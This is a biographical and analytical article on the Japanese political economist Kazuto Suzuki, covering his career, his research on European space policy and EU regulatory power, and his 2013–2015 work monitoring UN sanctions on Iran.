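# Kazuto Suzuki: career and work in space policy, sanctions and economic security

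## Education and career from 1993 to 2026

Kazuto Suzuki (b. 1970) is a Japanese scholar of international political economy, the study of how politics and markets affect each other across borders. He is a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy and director of the Institute of Geoeconomics (IOG), a Tokyo think tank within the International House of Japan. People consult him on questions that involve both technology and foreign policy, such as whether sanctions work or how a country should protect its advanced technology. According to his World Policy Conference profile, he sits on many Japanese government advisory committees, including the Cabinet Office's committee on space policy.

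Suzuki first researched space policy and European regulation. From 2013 to 2015 he helped monitor United Nations sanctions on Iran. Since 2020 he has worked in Tokyo, mostly on economic security, which means protecting a country from harm done through trade, supply chains, investment or technology.

### Degrees and posts

The table below follows the University of Tokyo's CV of Suzuki, which is the most detailed record of his career. The two rows on his time in Paris and at Princeton come from his profile on the International House of Japan's website, because the CV omits both periods.

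| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Master's course in international relations | Ritsumeikan University |
| 1996–2000 | Doctorate in contemporary European studies | Sussex European Institute, University of Sussex |
| Undated | Research assistant | Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, Paris |
| 2000–2005 | Lecturer | University of Tsukuba |
| 2005–2008 | Associate professor | University of Tsukuba |
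| 2008–2011 | Associate professor | Hokkaido University |
| 2011–2013 | Professor | Hokkaido University |
| 2012–2013 | Visiting researcher | Princeton University |
| 2013–2015 | Member of the panel of experts on Iran sanctions | UN Security Council |
| 2015–2020 | Professor | Hokkaido University |
| 2020– | Professor | University of Tokyo |
| 2022– | Director | Institute of Geoeconomics |

Suzuki's CV begins with his master's course at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto and lists no first degree. English-language profiles mention only that he graduated from the university's Department of International Relations, which readers could easily take to mean a bachelor's degree. He started his doctorate at Sussex in 1996 and, while still a student, published a book on globalisation and the nation-state with Fukuji Taguchi. His CV and Nippon.com profile both date the doctorate to 2000.

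Several profiles mention that Suzuki was an assistant researcher at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French defence and security think tank in Paris, but none gives a year. He probably held the job before or around 2000, but the only evidence for this is that the profiles list it between Sussex and Tsukuba.

The biographies differ most plainly on Suzuki's time at Tsukuba. His CV lists him as a lecturer for his first five years there and as an associate professor from 2005. The International House of Japan, the World Policy Conference and ROLES, a security research group inside the University of Tokyo, all list him as an associate professor for the whole period from 2000 to 2008. ROLES adds that he taught part-time at Ritsumeikan and Kitakyushu in those years. The CV is almost certainly right, because the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists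 him as a lecturer at Tsukuba in 2002 and 2003 and as an associate professor from 2005. The shorter profiles probably give his last rank at Tsukuba for his whole time there.

Many profiles repeat the other version, but this doesn't strengthen it. Those of the International House of Japan, the Estonian research centre ICDS and the Brussels research centre CSDS share whole sentences, so they count as one source. The years in the NII database follow research projects rather than appointments, and they place Suzuki at Tokyo from 2019 and at Hokkaido until 2021. The database is therefore good evidence of his rank but poor evidence of when he moved.

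Suzuki's first grant as principal investigator, in 2002 and 2003, funded work on European aerospace policy under globalisation. His next, from 2005 to 2007, funded a study of how Europe controls exports of dual-use items, meaning products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. He was working on export controls about eight years before he joined the UN panel, and well before economic security became a popular subject in Japan.

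He moved to Hokkaido University, in Sapporo, as an associate professor in 2008 and became a full professor in 2011, the year he published the book on space and international politics that later won the Suntory Prize. Many English profiles list him only as "Professor of International Politics" for this period, omitting his three years as associate professor. His CV lists him in the Graduate School of Public Policy throughout, but a 2013 Hokkaido University notice about the prize lists him in the law faculty. He seems to have belonged to both, since the NII database lists them together for 2016 and 2017.

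Profiles of Suzuki also differ on which part of Princeton hosted him for a year from 2012 to 2013. ICDS and the International House of Japan name the School of Public and International Affairs. An older profile at Panthéon-Sorbonne University lists the Woodrow Wilson School, which was the same school's name until 2020. ROLES instead names an institute for international and regional studies. His CV does not resolve the difference.

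Suzuki's CV places him at Hokkaido University until 2013, on the UN panel until 2015, and then at Hokkaido again. But his Panthéon-Sorbonne profile, which dates from his time on the panel, also describes him as a professor at Hokkaido's law school. He may have kept his chair while on leave, though none of the biographies explains the arrangement. His entry in a Hokkaido University annual report (2016) gives his last day on the panel as 31 July 2015, and several profiles give the same month. After returning, he won a grant for 2016 to 2018 to study what Security Council sanctions contribute to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

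Suzuki joined the University of Tokyo in 2020. Most profiles describe him as professor of science and technology policy, but the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI) calls him professor of "Global Political Economy". His CV gives his rank without a subject and lists both subjects among his research fields. His courses for the 2025 academic year included global political economy, the European Union, science and technology in international relations, and the governance of space activities.

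He also became director of the IOG in 2022. His title there is "Director & Group Head, Economic Security" because he leads both the institute and one of its research groups. The byline of Suzuki (2025), *De la seguridad económica a la geoeconomía*, an article for a Spanish publisher, wrongly calls him director of economic security at an institute of the University of Tokyo, but the university and the IOG are separate employers.

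Suzuki appears to hold both Tokyo posts as of late 2026. The NII database lists him at the University of Tokyo for 2026, and the Institute of Geoeconomics' list of his research gives his title as director and includes a discussion of that year's US-China summit. In September 2026 the institute published the Japanese version of *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026), a paper on how allied governments should decide which goods and technologies matter most.

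Two of his lesser roles may have ended. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney lists him as the current president of the Japan Association of International Security and Trade, a scholarly society, but the International House of Japan says he "has been" its president, which could mean that his term is over. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research listed him as a research director in April 2025, but it is unclear whether he kept that role into 2026.

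### Sanctions, export controls, economic security and geoeconomics

Suzuki's subjects overlap, and people often use the terms loosely. Sanctions and export controls are government tools, economic security is a goal they can serve, and geoeconomics is a field of study.

A sanction is a penalty that one or more governments impose on a country, company or person, usually to change their behaviour. It can freeze bank accounts, bar travel or forbid trade. On 16 November 2026, for example, the European Union announced that it had expanded its measures against Russia by sanctioning more than 100 people and organisations (Nadeau, 2026, *The Era of Economic Security Is Over*, IOG bulletin). A European company that keeps doing business with a sanctioned person or organisation generally breaks the law.

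In his slides *UN Sanctions on Iran and the Situation after Their Relaxation*, Suzuki explains the legal basis of UN sanctions. The Security Council first finds a threat to international peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and Article 25 then obliges every member state to carry out the Council's decision. Suzuki therefore considers UN sanctions the only ones that are binding worldwide. The United States and the EU also impose their own sanctions, which affect banking, the oil trade and insurance. Their laws do not automatically bind traders in third countries, although those traders may still have good commercial reasons to comply.

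An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. Whether a licence is needed depends first on the item. A maker of precision machine tools may need one even when the customer has a clean record, whereas a sanctioned company may be unable to buy even ordinary goods. Governments also maintain export controls in quiet times and apply them to friendly countries as well as hostile ones. They impose sanctions in response to something the target has done, and can lift them when the target changes course.

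The US-led limits on sales of advanced semiconductors to Chinese companies are a current example. Kajitani (2026) writes in *China's Industrial Competitiveness and Its Open-Technology Strategy* that the limits also affected instruction set architectures, the basic sets of commands that a processor can carry out. The British company Arm has a large share of that market. China's government and companies responded by putting their effort into RISC-V, an open-source alternative, and Kajitani thinks this helped somewhat to keep Chinese chip development moving. The limits also come close to being a sanction, because their purpose is to hold back one country's industry, even though the licence requirement applies to a product.

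Economic security is broader than either tool. A government can pursue it with export controls, but also with subsidies, stockpiles or rules about suppliers. Japan's version has four main parts, according to the Wilson Center's *How Japan Defines Economic Security*: a stable supply of critical goods, safe infrastructure, support for advanced technology and a system of secret patents. Suzuki gave an example from the infrastructure part in an interview with World Geostrategic Insights, an online foreign affairs publication. An infrastructure company must get the government's approval before it buys systems from abroad, so it cannot buy from a hostile country even if the product is cheaper or more efficient. The rule is meant to remove a weakness before another state can exploit it, not to punish past conduct.

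The scope of the term "economic security" is disputed. In *Understanding Japan's Approach to Economic Security*, written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Suzuki argues that the Japanese discussion assumes a deliberate act, such as another government halting exports or someone hiding malicious software in key infrastructure. American usage is broader and can include job security or food security, and American discussions of resilient supply chains also cover natural disasters and pandemic lockdowns. If an earthquake stopped a chip factory, Americans could treat the shortage as an economic security problem, but the Japanese definition would exclude it. The distinction matters more for diplomacy than for preparation, since a stockpile is equally useful whatever caused the shortage.

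Geoeconomics is the study of how states use economic means for political and strategic ends, and of how geography and power shape trade. In his 2025 article, Suzuki writes that geopolitics and geoeconomics both start from the premise that geography defines states, but that geoeconomics concentrates on a country's economic resources and the role these give it in the international order. According to his *Disruptions to the Rules-Based International Order and the Rise of Geoeconomics* (2024), the post-war order kept politics and economics apart, on the assumption that countries would go on depending on each other economically even during political disputes. States have since begun using that dependence to coerce one another.

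Some writers use "geoeconomics" to mean the practice rather than the study of it. Slides from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, cite Robert Blackwill and Jennifer Harris's 2016 book *War by Other Means* for a definition of geoeconomics as "the use of economic tools for strategic purposes". Suzuki uses the word in both senses. In the interview, he treats geoeconomics as a field of study. In *The shift from economic security to geoeconomics*, an article from May 2024, he uses it to describe how countries defend themselves with economic security policy and also try to influence others, for instance through industrial policy. A less ambiguous name for the practice is economic statecraft, which means a government's deliberate use of economic tools to influence other states.

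Geoeconomics examines cases such as China's restriction of rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Japan depended on China for these metals, which manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Within a few years, Japanese companies and government agencies had developed other supply chains and new technology, which reduced China's leverage. Bromley and colleagues treat the episode as a classic example of how a target adapts. They conclude that a state tends to weaken such leverage by using it, so any measure of its strength has to account for how fast the target can find substitutes.

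## Research on space policy and European regulation

Suzuki's first large research subject was why European governments build rockets and satellites together. He published *Policy Logics and Institutions of European Space Collaboration* (2003) while teaching at Tsukuba. The book probably grew out of his Sussex thesis, although the publisher doesn't present it as a revised thesis. It came out three years after his doctorate, its subject suits the degree, and Peter Holmes, who taught the economics of European integration at Sussex, wrote one of the endorsements on the publisher's page.

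### Policy logics and the 2003 book

European states have cooperated in space since the early 1960s, although governments have good reasons to keep space technology to themselves. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with missiles, and satellites help armies see, communicate and navigate. Neorealism, the theory that states mostly worry about their power and security relative to one another, therefore gives little reason to expect close cooperation. Suzuki wanted a framework that could explain this cooperation by considering both pressure from abroad and decision-making at home.

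Suzuki explained European space policy through "policy logic", the reasoning that leads policy-makers to back a programme. The main logics in his work on Europe are technology, commerce, autonomy and military use. For example, one government may support a new launcher because its engineers will learn from building it, another because launches can be sold, and a third because it doesn't want to depend on the United States for launches. Governments can therefore cooperate on a programme without agreeing on its purpose.

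Institutions matter in this account because they determine which logics can be expressed. Suzuki compared rational choice institutionalism, which treats institutions as devices that make it easier for states to reach and keep agreements, with historical institutionalism, which holds that institutions also shape what people want and consider reasonable. His attention to how differences between organisations build up over decades places him closer to the historical institutionalists. According to his University of Tokyo CV, he published a chapter in 2009 that presented policy logic as a constructivist way of analysing decisions. Constructivists hold that ideas help to form interests rather than merely serve them.

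The book covers three periods. In the first, from 1960 to 1973, Europe had separate organisations for space research (ESRO) and launchers (ELDO). The second covers the early years of the European Space Agency (ESA), from the Ariane launcher to the Columbus laboratory, and Suzuki analyses it through the logics of autonomy and technology. Ariane fits the logic of autonomy well because it gave Europe its own way into orbit. Columbus is hard to explain as a bid for independence because it was a module for an American-led space station. The third period follows the end of the Cold War. Throughout, Suzuki treats the United States as the main source of outside pressure on European choices.

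Explaining policy through policy logics risks circular reasoning. If a researcher infers a government's logic from the programmes it supports, that logic can't explain why it supported them. Suzuki needed separate evidence of what officials were thinking, and Holmes's endorsement describes interviews with all the key players. Holmes also praised Suzuki for showing which other options had been open rather than treating each outcome as inevitable. Helen Wallace of the European University Institute called the study pioneering. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so this praise is weak evidence of how other scholars received the framework, but the interviews do partly address the circularity problem.

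Suzuki soon used the same approach to advise the Japanese government. In slides for an education ministry committee in September 2004, he listed science, military use, industry, technology and autonomy as the aims that research can serve, and argued that a debate confined to science and technology would miss the point. He told the committee that European governments treated research as a way to reach national goals. He said these governments, especially the French, were very conscious of American dominance but wanted to avoid being at the mercy of the United States rather than to challenge it.

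The slides also describe a choice between autonomy and efficiency. A country should develop a strategically indispensable technology itself, whatever the cost. For other technologies, relying on foreign suppliers can be sensible if it is efficient and doesn't make the country more vulnerable. Suzuki complained that Japan had no agreed idea of what kind of country it wanted to be, which made it hard to decide what a space programme should contribute.

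### Galileo and the two European institutions

The article in which Suzuki uses the framework in most detail is about Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Like the American Global Positioning System (GPS), Galileo lets a receiver work out its location from satellite signals. The French think tank Ifri, in *Galileo, the Long Road to European Autonomy* (2010), dates the EU's launch of the programme to 1999 and describes strategic independence as one of its purposes. Galileo brought together the EU and ESA, which had developed separately and worked by different rules.

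Suzuki (2002), in *European Strategy for Space and Galileo Project*, gives three reasons why space was kept separate from the European Community. The founders of European space cooperation had experience of CERN, the particle physics laboratory that governments ran together outside the Community; space was strategically important; and Britain, then the most advanced European country in the field, was not a Community member. Governments therefore set up ESRO and ELDO as separate bodies in 1962 and merged them into ESA in 1975.

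Suzuki argues that two rules let each ESA member follow its own policy logic without persuading the others to share it. Under optional participation, a government joins and pays for only the programmes it wants. Under *juste retour*, or fair return, ESA places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. One country can fund launchers while another funds Earth observation, and both can tell their taxpayers that the money goes to domestic companies. An essay on E-International Relations, a website for students of the subject, quotes his description of ESA as a "coalition of weaks", meaning states that were weak in space compared with powers such as the United States and Russia.

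The European Commission, the EU's executive, began to take an interest in space in 1988 through its work on research and development. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to gain influence over space programmes, but failed. Suzuki argues that it failed because it challenged ESA on the logic of technology, which was ESA's own focus. The Commission then turned to the logic of commerce and promoted uses of satellites and a market for space services. It had more to offer there, and could be useful without displacing ESA.

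In 2000 the EU and ESA adopted a joint European Strategy for Space, based on the logics of technology, commerce and military use. They also took decisions on Galileo that year, but Suzuki saw four difficulties. The United States wanted to preserve GPS's monopoly, many member states were nervous about the security uses, the funding was not settled, and the EU and ESA still worked differently. He concluded that closer relations would not lead to a merger soon, because governments would want to keep the ESA arrangements that let them pursue their own logics. Even if the EU acquired a formal role in space, he expected policy-making to stay as it was in ESA.

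The prediction about a merger was correct. The EU and ESA signed a framework agreement in 2003, and the Lisbon Treaty gave the EU an explicit role in space in 2009, but the two remained separate. *Overview of EU Space Policy* (Japan's Mission to the EU, 2023) says the EU mainly represents demand, meaning the users of satellite services, while ESA mainly handles supply. *Finding space for the European Space Agency* (Lieberman and Hoerber, 2024) still classifies ESA as an intergovernmental body outside the EU. The E-International Relations essay had suggested that the two might be indistinguishable in ten years.

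His second expectation has held up less well. Aradi recounts in *The EU's Space Policy Framework from a Defence and Security Policy Approach* that the EU's Space Programme Regulation created an EU space agency, EUSPA, in 2021. ESA oversaw Galileo's development, but EUSPA took over running the EU's programmes. Lieberman and Hoerber describe ESA as the most important European space agency only "until recently". ESA's way of working survived, as Suzuki expected, but the EU built a second system beside it, with its own law and agency, so ESA's model no longer covers European space policy as a whole.

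*The Institutional Origins of the Commercialization of the Space Economy in Europe*, a chapter on the history of the sector, identifies fair return, one of the rules that kept ESA attractive to governments, as an obstacle to a competitive space industry. An agency that has to spread contracts by nationality can't always choose the cheapest or best supplier. This supports Suzuki's explanation, since governments have kept a rule that is commercially inefficient but politically useful.

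### The 2011 book and Japan's space policy

Suzuki extended his research on space beyond Europe in *Space Development and International Politics* (宇宙開発と国際政治), which Iwanami Shoten published in March 2011. In 2012 it won the 34th Suntory Prize in the politics and economics category. According to the Suntory Foundation's *Suntory Prize for Social Sciences and Humanities*, the three-million-yen award goes to original work in Japanese that takes a broad view of society, and the judges look especially for rising researchers. Yūichi Hosoya of Keio University reviewed the book for a book-review newspaper, and reviews also appeared in journals of international law, security studies and international relations. The law journal's reviewer worked at JAXA, Japan's space agency.

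In an essay on space and international politics, written for the journal *Gaikō* soon after the book, Suzuki argued that governments had raced to the Moon partly to show off their technology, and that they lost much of their reason to pay for such displays when the Cold War ended. He was particularly sceptical about human spaceflight, and in a June 2011 newspaper piece marking its fiftieth anniversary he asked what the cost and danger were for. During the Cold War, satellites photographed closed countries, carried military orders and helped nuclear submarines determine their position. By contrast with the prestige projects, they became even more important afterwards, because drones and precision weapons depend on satellite links and positioning.

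That dependence also makes satellites worth attacking. China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile in 2007, and in 2009 an American communications satellite collided with a retired Russian one. Suzuki estimated that each event created tens of thousands of pieces of debris. Debris in orbit travels at about eight kilometres a second, so one collision can cause others. Everyone who uses space would gain from sharing information about objects in orbit. But a government that reveals a spy satellite's orbit tells its opponents when to hide things from the satellite and where to aim if they want to attack it. Suzuki thought that reconciling openness about debris with secrecy about military satellites would be the main problem for any agreement.

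In 2011 Suzuki was a main speaker at a public event of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. He addressed officials there before a group of government experts began work on space security. From 2011 to 2013 a research grant funded his study of how the spread of space technology was changing world politics. He had planned to concentrate on Latin America in the second year but switched to Asia because new space programmes were growing so quickly there, according to his report for 2012.

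In 1969 Japan's parliament resolved that space development should be for peaceful purposes only. Officials took this to mean that the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, could not develop, own, operate or use space systems. In 1985 the government let the forces use systems that were commercially available, or others that did the same job, but still didn't let them own any.

Suzuki argues in the *Gaikō* essay that the 1969 rule preventing Japan's military from owning satellites caused few problems for a long time, because Japan was defending a limited territory and could rely mostly on ground communications. In 1998, North Korea fired a Taepodong missile over Japan, and the government decided that it needed satellites to watch its neighbours. Because the military could not own them, the government gave them to the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's administrative office, which set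 up a satellite intelligence centre. Suzuki considered this a distorted arrangement that did little for Japan's security.

The Basic Space Law of 2008 reinterpreted the 1969 resolution, allowing Japan to develop space systems that contributed to its own security and to international peace. Suzuki had written a monograph on space as a new security issue for Japan in 2007, and he explained the law to European readers in a yearbook chapter in August 2008. In the later essay he stresses the reference to international peace. Japanese forces were by then taking part in UN peacekeeping and in operations against pirates in the Gulf of Aden, far from Japan's own communications networks. He also notes that the law defines security broadly enough to include disasters and poverty. He wanted Japan to help track debris over the Asia-Pacific, which had too few radars and telescopes.

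The law made military use possible, but policy developed more slowly. According to a 2013 commentary from the Nakasone Peace Institute, the law passed with cross-party support and permits such use within Japan's policy of exclusive self-defence. The commentary's writer found that a later government plan listed security as its first priority but covered it only briefly and gave more weight to industry.

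Suzuki has since taken a direct part in this policy as a member of the Cabinet Office's space policy committee, though the United States Studies Centre profile doesn't say when he joined. He very probably also chairs its subcommittee on space security, since the Cabinet Office's minutes of the 64th meeting, on 12 May 2025, name the chair only as "Suzuki". At that meeting the deputy chair asked the government to clarify how self-defence applies in space and whether the security treaty with the United States covers an attack on a Japanese satellite.

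Suzuki argued in 2024 that the government should buy services from private space companies, and that Japanese companies should look for less crowded markets. When a government buys a service, such as satellite images or a launch, the company owns and runs the equipment. The company gains a reliable customer and can try to sell the same service to others. In a commentary for the IOG that November, he considered what Donald Trump's second term could mean for space policy and how the Japanese government and companies should prepare.

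His advice came as Japan was spending much more on space. The government budgeted 894.5 billion yen for it in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Cabinet Office slides from that April. It also began a ten-year Space Strategy Fund worth one trillion yen. *Tokyo Boldly Pushes Into Future Of Aerospace With ¥1 Trillion Fund*, an Aviation Week article, connects the fund to a plan to double the domestic space market to eight trillion yen by the early 2030s. But in its 2023 space plan, quoted in economy ministry slides from March 2025, the government acknowledged that domestic demand is too small to sustain the supply chain and proposed using government orders to help companies expand abroad. The second half of Suzuki's advice is therefore at least as important as the first. Government contracts can get a company started, but it will also need foreign customers, and it is more likely to find them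 where it isn't competing directly with the largest American firms.

### The EU as a "regulatory empire"

While he was writing about space, Suzuki also studied how the EU influences companies outside its borders. In 2006 he wrote a chapter on the EU as a "regulatory empire" for a Japanese book about empires, and in 2008 he wrote one on power in the global market. He and the political scientist Ken Endō then edited *The EU's Regulatory Power* (EUの規制力, 2012), and Suzuki wrote its chapters on how to define that power and what it meant for Japan.

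The argument starts from the size of the European market. If the EU bans a chemical in electrical goods, a Japanese manufacturer has no vote on the rule but must comply to sell in Europe, and few large manufacturers can afford to leave that market. Running a single production line is often cheaper than making a separate version for Europe, so the company removes the chemical from all its products, including those sold in Japan. It may even want Japan to adopt the same rule so that its local competitors bear the same cost. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford called a very similar process the "Brussels effect", the name by which most English-speaking readers now know it.

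This kind of power is strongest when a company needs European customers and can't easily make a separate product for them. If the product is easy to adapt, the company can follow EU rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere. Access to its market also gives the EU little to bargain with when governments aren't selling anything to Europe.

Suzuki examined space security during his year at Princeton. In his slides *Space Security*, he asks whether Europe is a credible diplomatic actor. He lists its strengths as experience in multilateral negotiation, an ability to set the agenda and a reputation for representing common interests, and its main weakness as a lack of coherence, since its members differ in opinions, interests and strategies. In 2008 the EU had proposed a code of conduct for space, asking countries to restrain their behaviour through national laws and to share warnings of possible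 collisions. The code was not legally binding, so the EU had to persuade other governments to follow it. The Obama administration was favourable, but Suzuki reported in *Gaikō* that American critics feared the code would restrict the United States, and that Washington had not yet taken a formal position.

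## Monitoring UN sanctions on Iran, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Suzuki joined the Panel of Experts, a group of up to eight specialists that monitored UN sanctions on Iran from 2010 to January 2016. The Security Council had passed four sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010 because it suspected that Iran's nuclear programme was not purely peaceful. Among other things, they banned Iran from enriching uranium, testing missiles that could carry nuclear weapons and exporting arms. They also required other countries to stop sales of goods that might help Iran's nuclear and missile work.

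### The Panel and its members

The Council created the Panel in resolution 1929, the last of the four. Its members gathered information on how states applied the sanctions, investigated suspected violations and recommended improvements. They could not punish anyone. They reported to a sanctions committee of all fifteen Council members, and it was up to the committee to act on their findings.

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed Suzuki on 17 October 2013 to the Panel seat that Kenichiro Matsubayashi had vacated, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1737 (2006)* (2013). About five weeks later, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed an interim nuclear deal, the Joint Plan of Action. UN sanctions stayed fully in force, but governments were negotiating their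 removal during nearly all of Suzuki's time monitoring them for the Panel.

In his *Letter dated 2 July 2014 from the Secretary-General to the President*, Ban (2014) named the members for the following year and gave each a field, which for Suzuki was maritime transport.

| Member | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Mowaffaq Al-Refai | Jordan | Conventional arms |
| Jonathan Brewer | United Kingdom | Finance |
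| Chunjie Li | China | Export control |
| Thomas Mazet | Germany | Customs |
| Jacqueline Shire | United States | Nuclear technology |
| Kazuto Suzuki | Japan | Maritime transport |
| Elena Vodopolova | Russia | Missile technology |
| Salomé Zourabichvili (coordinator) | France | Arms control and non-proliferation policy |

A year later, in his *Letter dated 30 June 2015 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, Ban (2015) named seven experts, not including Suzuki, and left the eighth seat open. He gave no reason for the change. The old mandate ended on 9 July, and Hokkaido University recorded Suzuki's last day of service as about three weeks later. Whichever date is right, he left within weeks of the final nuclear agreement, which negotiators reached on 14 July.

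### How a case reached the Panel

A case usually began when a government received intelligence that a cargo might be going to Iran's nuclear or missile programme. The government stopped and inspected the cargo, seized anything suspicious, and then had to report the seizure to the sanctions committee. The Panel could ask to see the goods, take samples and trace the names on the shipping documents. It then sent the committee a confidential report with its finding.

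The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) states that no state had ever met the deadline of five working days for reporting an inspection. Reports arrived from a few months to several years late. Some governments had already disposed of the goods or returned them to the country they came from, leaving the Panel nothing to examine.

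All eight members, including Suzuki, signed this report and the one that followed in 2015, so the findings are collective and there is no way to tell which parts he wrote.

In the year to June 2014, the Panel investigated 30 cases involving dual-use items, consulted 32 states and made five inspection visits. Only three of the items, a shipment of carbon fibre and two of aluminium alloy, were on control lists. The rest fell below the control threshold, the technical specification above which an item is listed. Governments had stopped them under catch-all controls, which let a state block an unlisted item because of its suspected user or use.

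The carbon fibre was a comparatively easy case. In December 2012 a government seized 7,200 kilograms of it from a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The Panel took a sample, and the Japanese manufacturer, Toray, confirmed through forensic analysis that the material exceeded the threshold. The Panel also traced the shipper's address and fax number to an Iranian shipping line already under UN sanctions.

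### Why the inverters were hard to catch

A shipment of 670 inverters was much harder to judge. An inverter can control how fast a motor turns by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. Factories use inverters for many ordinary purposes, but Iran also needed them to drive the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium.

In November 2012, a government stopped the inverters on their way from China to Bandar Abbas. It did not report them to the committee until 5 November 2013. The Panel then had to work out whether the inverters were meant for centrifuges.

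The list was not enough to settle this. The manufacturer's specifications gave the inverters a maximum frequency of 400 hertz. If that figure was right, they were legal to sell, because inverters in that range were not controlled, and unsuitable for enrichment, because Iran's centrifuges at Natanz needed about 1,000 hertz.

The documents named a private individual in Tehran as the recipient and gave no information about who would use the inverters or for what. Such gaps were common. In eight of the 30 cases the Panel received no shipping documents, and in others the named recipient was a trading company or a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others.

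The Panel then asked whether someone could modify the inverters. Several experts from industry and government thought upgrading some of them to around 1,000 hertz would not be difficult, but the manufacturer insisted it was impossible. The Panel had not resolved the disagreement when it published its report, a year and a half after the seizure.

A customs officer would have had to make the same judgement before the ship left, with less information. Lowering the threshold to 400 hertz would cover these inverters, but would also require licences for much ordinary industrial equipment. The alternative is to rely on catch-all controls, which depend on intelligence about the buyer. The Panel found that states interpreted their catch-all rules differently, so one government might stop a cargo that another would let through.

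German prosecutors had obtained a technical document for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, with instructions to make purchases in the name of a "Chemical and petrochemical company". Iran's real petrochemical industry needed similar valves, so a seller could check the stated use, find it reasonable and still supply the reactor.

### Arms and ships

The Panel also investigated one official report of an arms shipment that year. On 5 March 2014 the Israeli navy stopped the *Klos C*, a Panamanian-flagged cargo ship, in the Red Sea. It was carrying 40 M-302 rockets, 181 mortars (120 mm) and about 400,000 rounds of ammunition, hidden in containers among bags of cement.

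Israeli officials told the Panel that the ship had taken on 100 containers at Bandar Abbas, including those with the weapons, and another 50 at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. Iraqi officials said the ship was empty when it reached Umm Qasr. If they were right, the weapons could not have been loaded in Iran. The Panel inspected the cargo and collected documents, but was still investigating when it finished its annual report.

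The Panel later concluded that the shipment violated Iran's obligations under resolution 1747. At the UN Security Council's *7265th meeting*, in September 2014, the committee's chair reported that Iran had not answered a letter about the incident. Britain and France endorsed the Panel's conclusion. The Russian delegate rejected it, arguing that the evidence of direct Iranian involvement was secondary and that the experts' conclusions were only their own views until the committee decided otherwise. The committee could therefore fail to agree on a response even when its experts had reached a clear conclusion.

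The Panel's tracking of the Irano Hind Shipping Company was probably the part of its work closest to Suzuki's assigned field. UN sanctions required states to freeze the company's assets, but its ships kept changing names and registered owners. In 2014 the Panel judged that the sanctions had made little difference to the ships' movements. Two of the company's oil tankers were still carrying crude to Syria the following year.

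### The quiet year of 2014 to 2015

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) said that the panel had found no new cases of prohibited procurement and that no state had reported any. It suggested that this might be because Iran was buying less, or because governments were holding back reports to avoid disturbing the nuclear talks.

The Panel could not tell which was right, because it depended heavily on states to report cases. Some governments told it that Iran was still buying items below the control thresholds but gave no supporting evidence. In April 2015 Britain told the Panel about an active Iranian nuclear procurement network, too late for the members to investigate before they finished. Another state described an attempt that January to buy compressors with false documents, but the supplier's parent company could find no record of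 such a request.

The British warning makes it unlikely that procurement had stopped altogether. But states had noticed a slowdown since mid-2013, before the interim deal, so diplomatic tact probably doesn't fully explain the fall in cases. The slowdown didn't extend to arms. The Panel counted an Iranian offer to supply the Lebanese army as a violation, although one member thought too little was known about its terms to call it an attempted transfer.

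### What Suzuki concluded about sanctions

In slides on the Iran sanctions made after he left the Panel, Suzuki thought that UN sanctions had delayed Iran's nuclear development but could hardly have stopped it. He also thought that they had exposed smugglers' methods, which made illegal trade easier to recognise, though nobody could track every route through third countries.

Suzuki doubted that targeted sanctions, which hit named people, companies and goods rather than a whole economy, could bring a government to negotiate. The ultimate aim was an agreement under which Iran would follow international rules. Blocking a shipment of centrifuge parts made the programme slower and more expensive, but gave Iran's leaders little incentive to talk.

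In his view, the measures the United States and the EU imposed on their own had a much larger economic effect. They made international payments difficult and cut Iran's oil exports. From 2010 the United States also strengthened its secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country. An Asian or European company could be penalized even if its trade with Iran did not pass through American territory.

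Still, he didn't think these measures made UN sanctions unnecessary. American and European pressure works best on a country that depends on American and European business, and is weaker if China or another country can replace that business. UN sanctions leave fewer gaps because they apply worldwide, and they give the effort more legitimacy. The Russian delegate raised the issue of legitimacy in September 2014, when he complained that unilateral sanctions had no basis in international law.

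The Panel's evidence largely supports Suzuki on the economic effects. Its members wrote in 2014 that unilateral sanctions had excluded most of Iran's large banks from the international financial system, and they cited the International Monetary Fund's finding that the economy had shrunk for two consecutive years. It is harder to show that these effects led Iran to negotiate, because Hassan Rouhani's election as president in June 2013 also revived the talks. The two causes are difficult to separate, since many Iranians supported Rouhani's negotiations in the hope of ending the sanctions.

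The Panel also noted that Iran was copying foreign components and making more of its own, and that sanctions had pushed the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military, to develop technology at home. Sanctions can slow a programme for several years but leave it less dependent on imports afterwards, which makes the delay they cause harder to measure.

### Independence and its limits

Suzuki's slides present the Panel as eight individuals, independent of their governments, who reached their conclusions by consensus. He thought this gave the findings international legitimacy. A conclusion that American, Russian and Chinese experts all accept is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda.

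Other members remembered the work less favourably. In April 2016 the International Institute for Strategic Studies and Columbia University held a workshop for former members. Izewicz summarised it in *Lessons learned from the work of the UN Panel of Experts* without attributing the complaints to individuals. The former members recalled that a political dispute had blocked publication of the Panel's first report, in 2011. After that, they balanced their reports carefully because they feared a Council member would block another. They conceded that expecting hostile readers had at least made them more precise.

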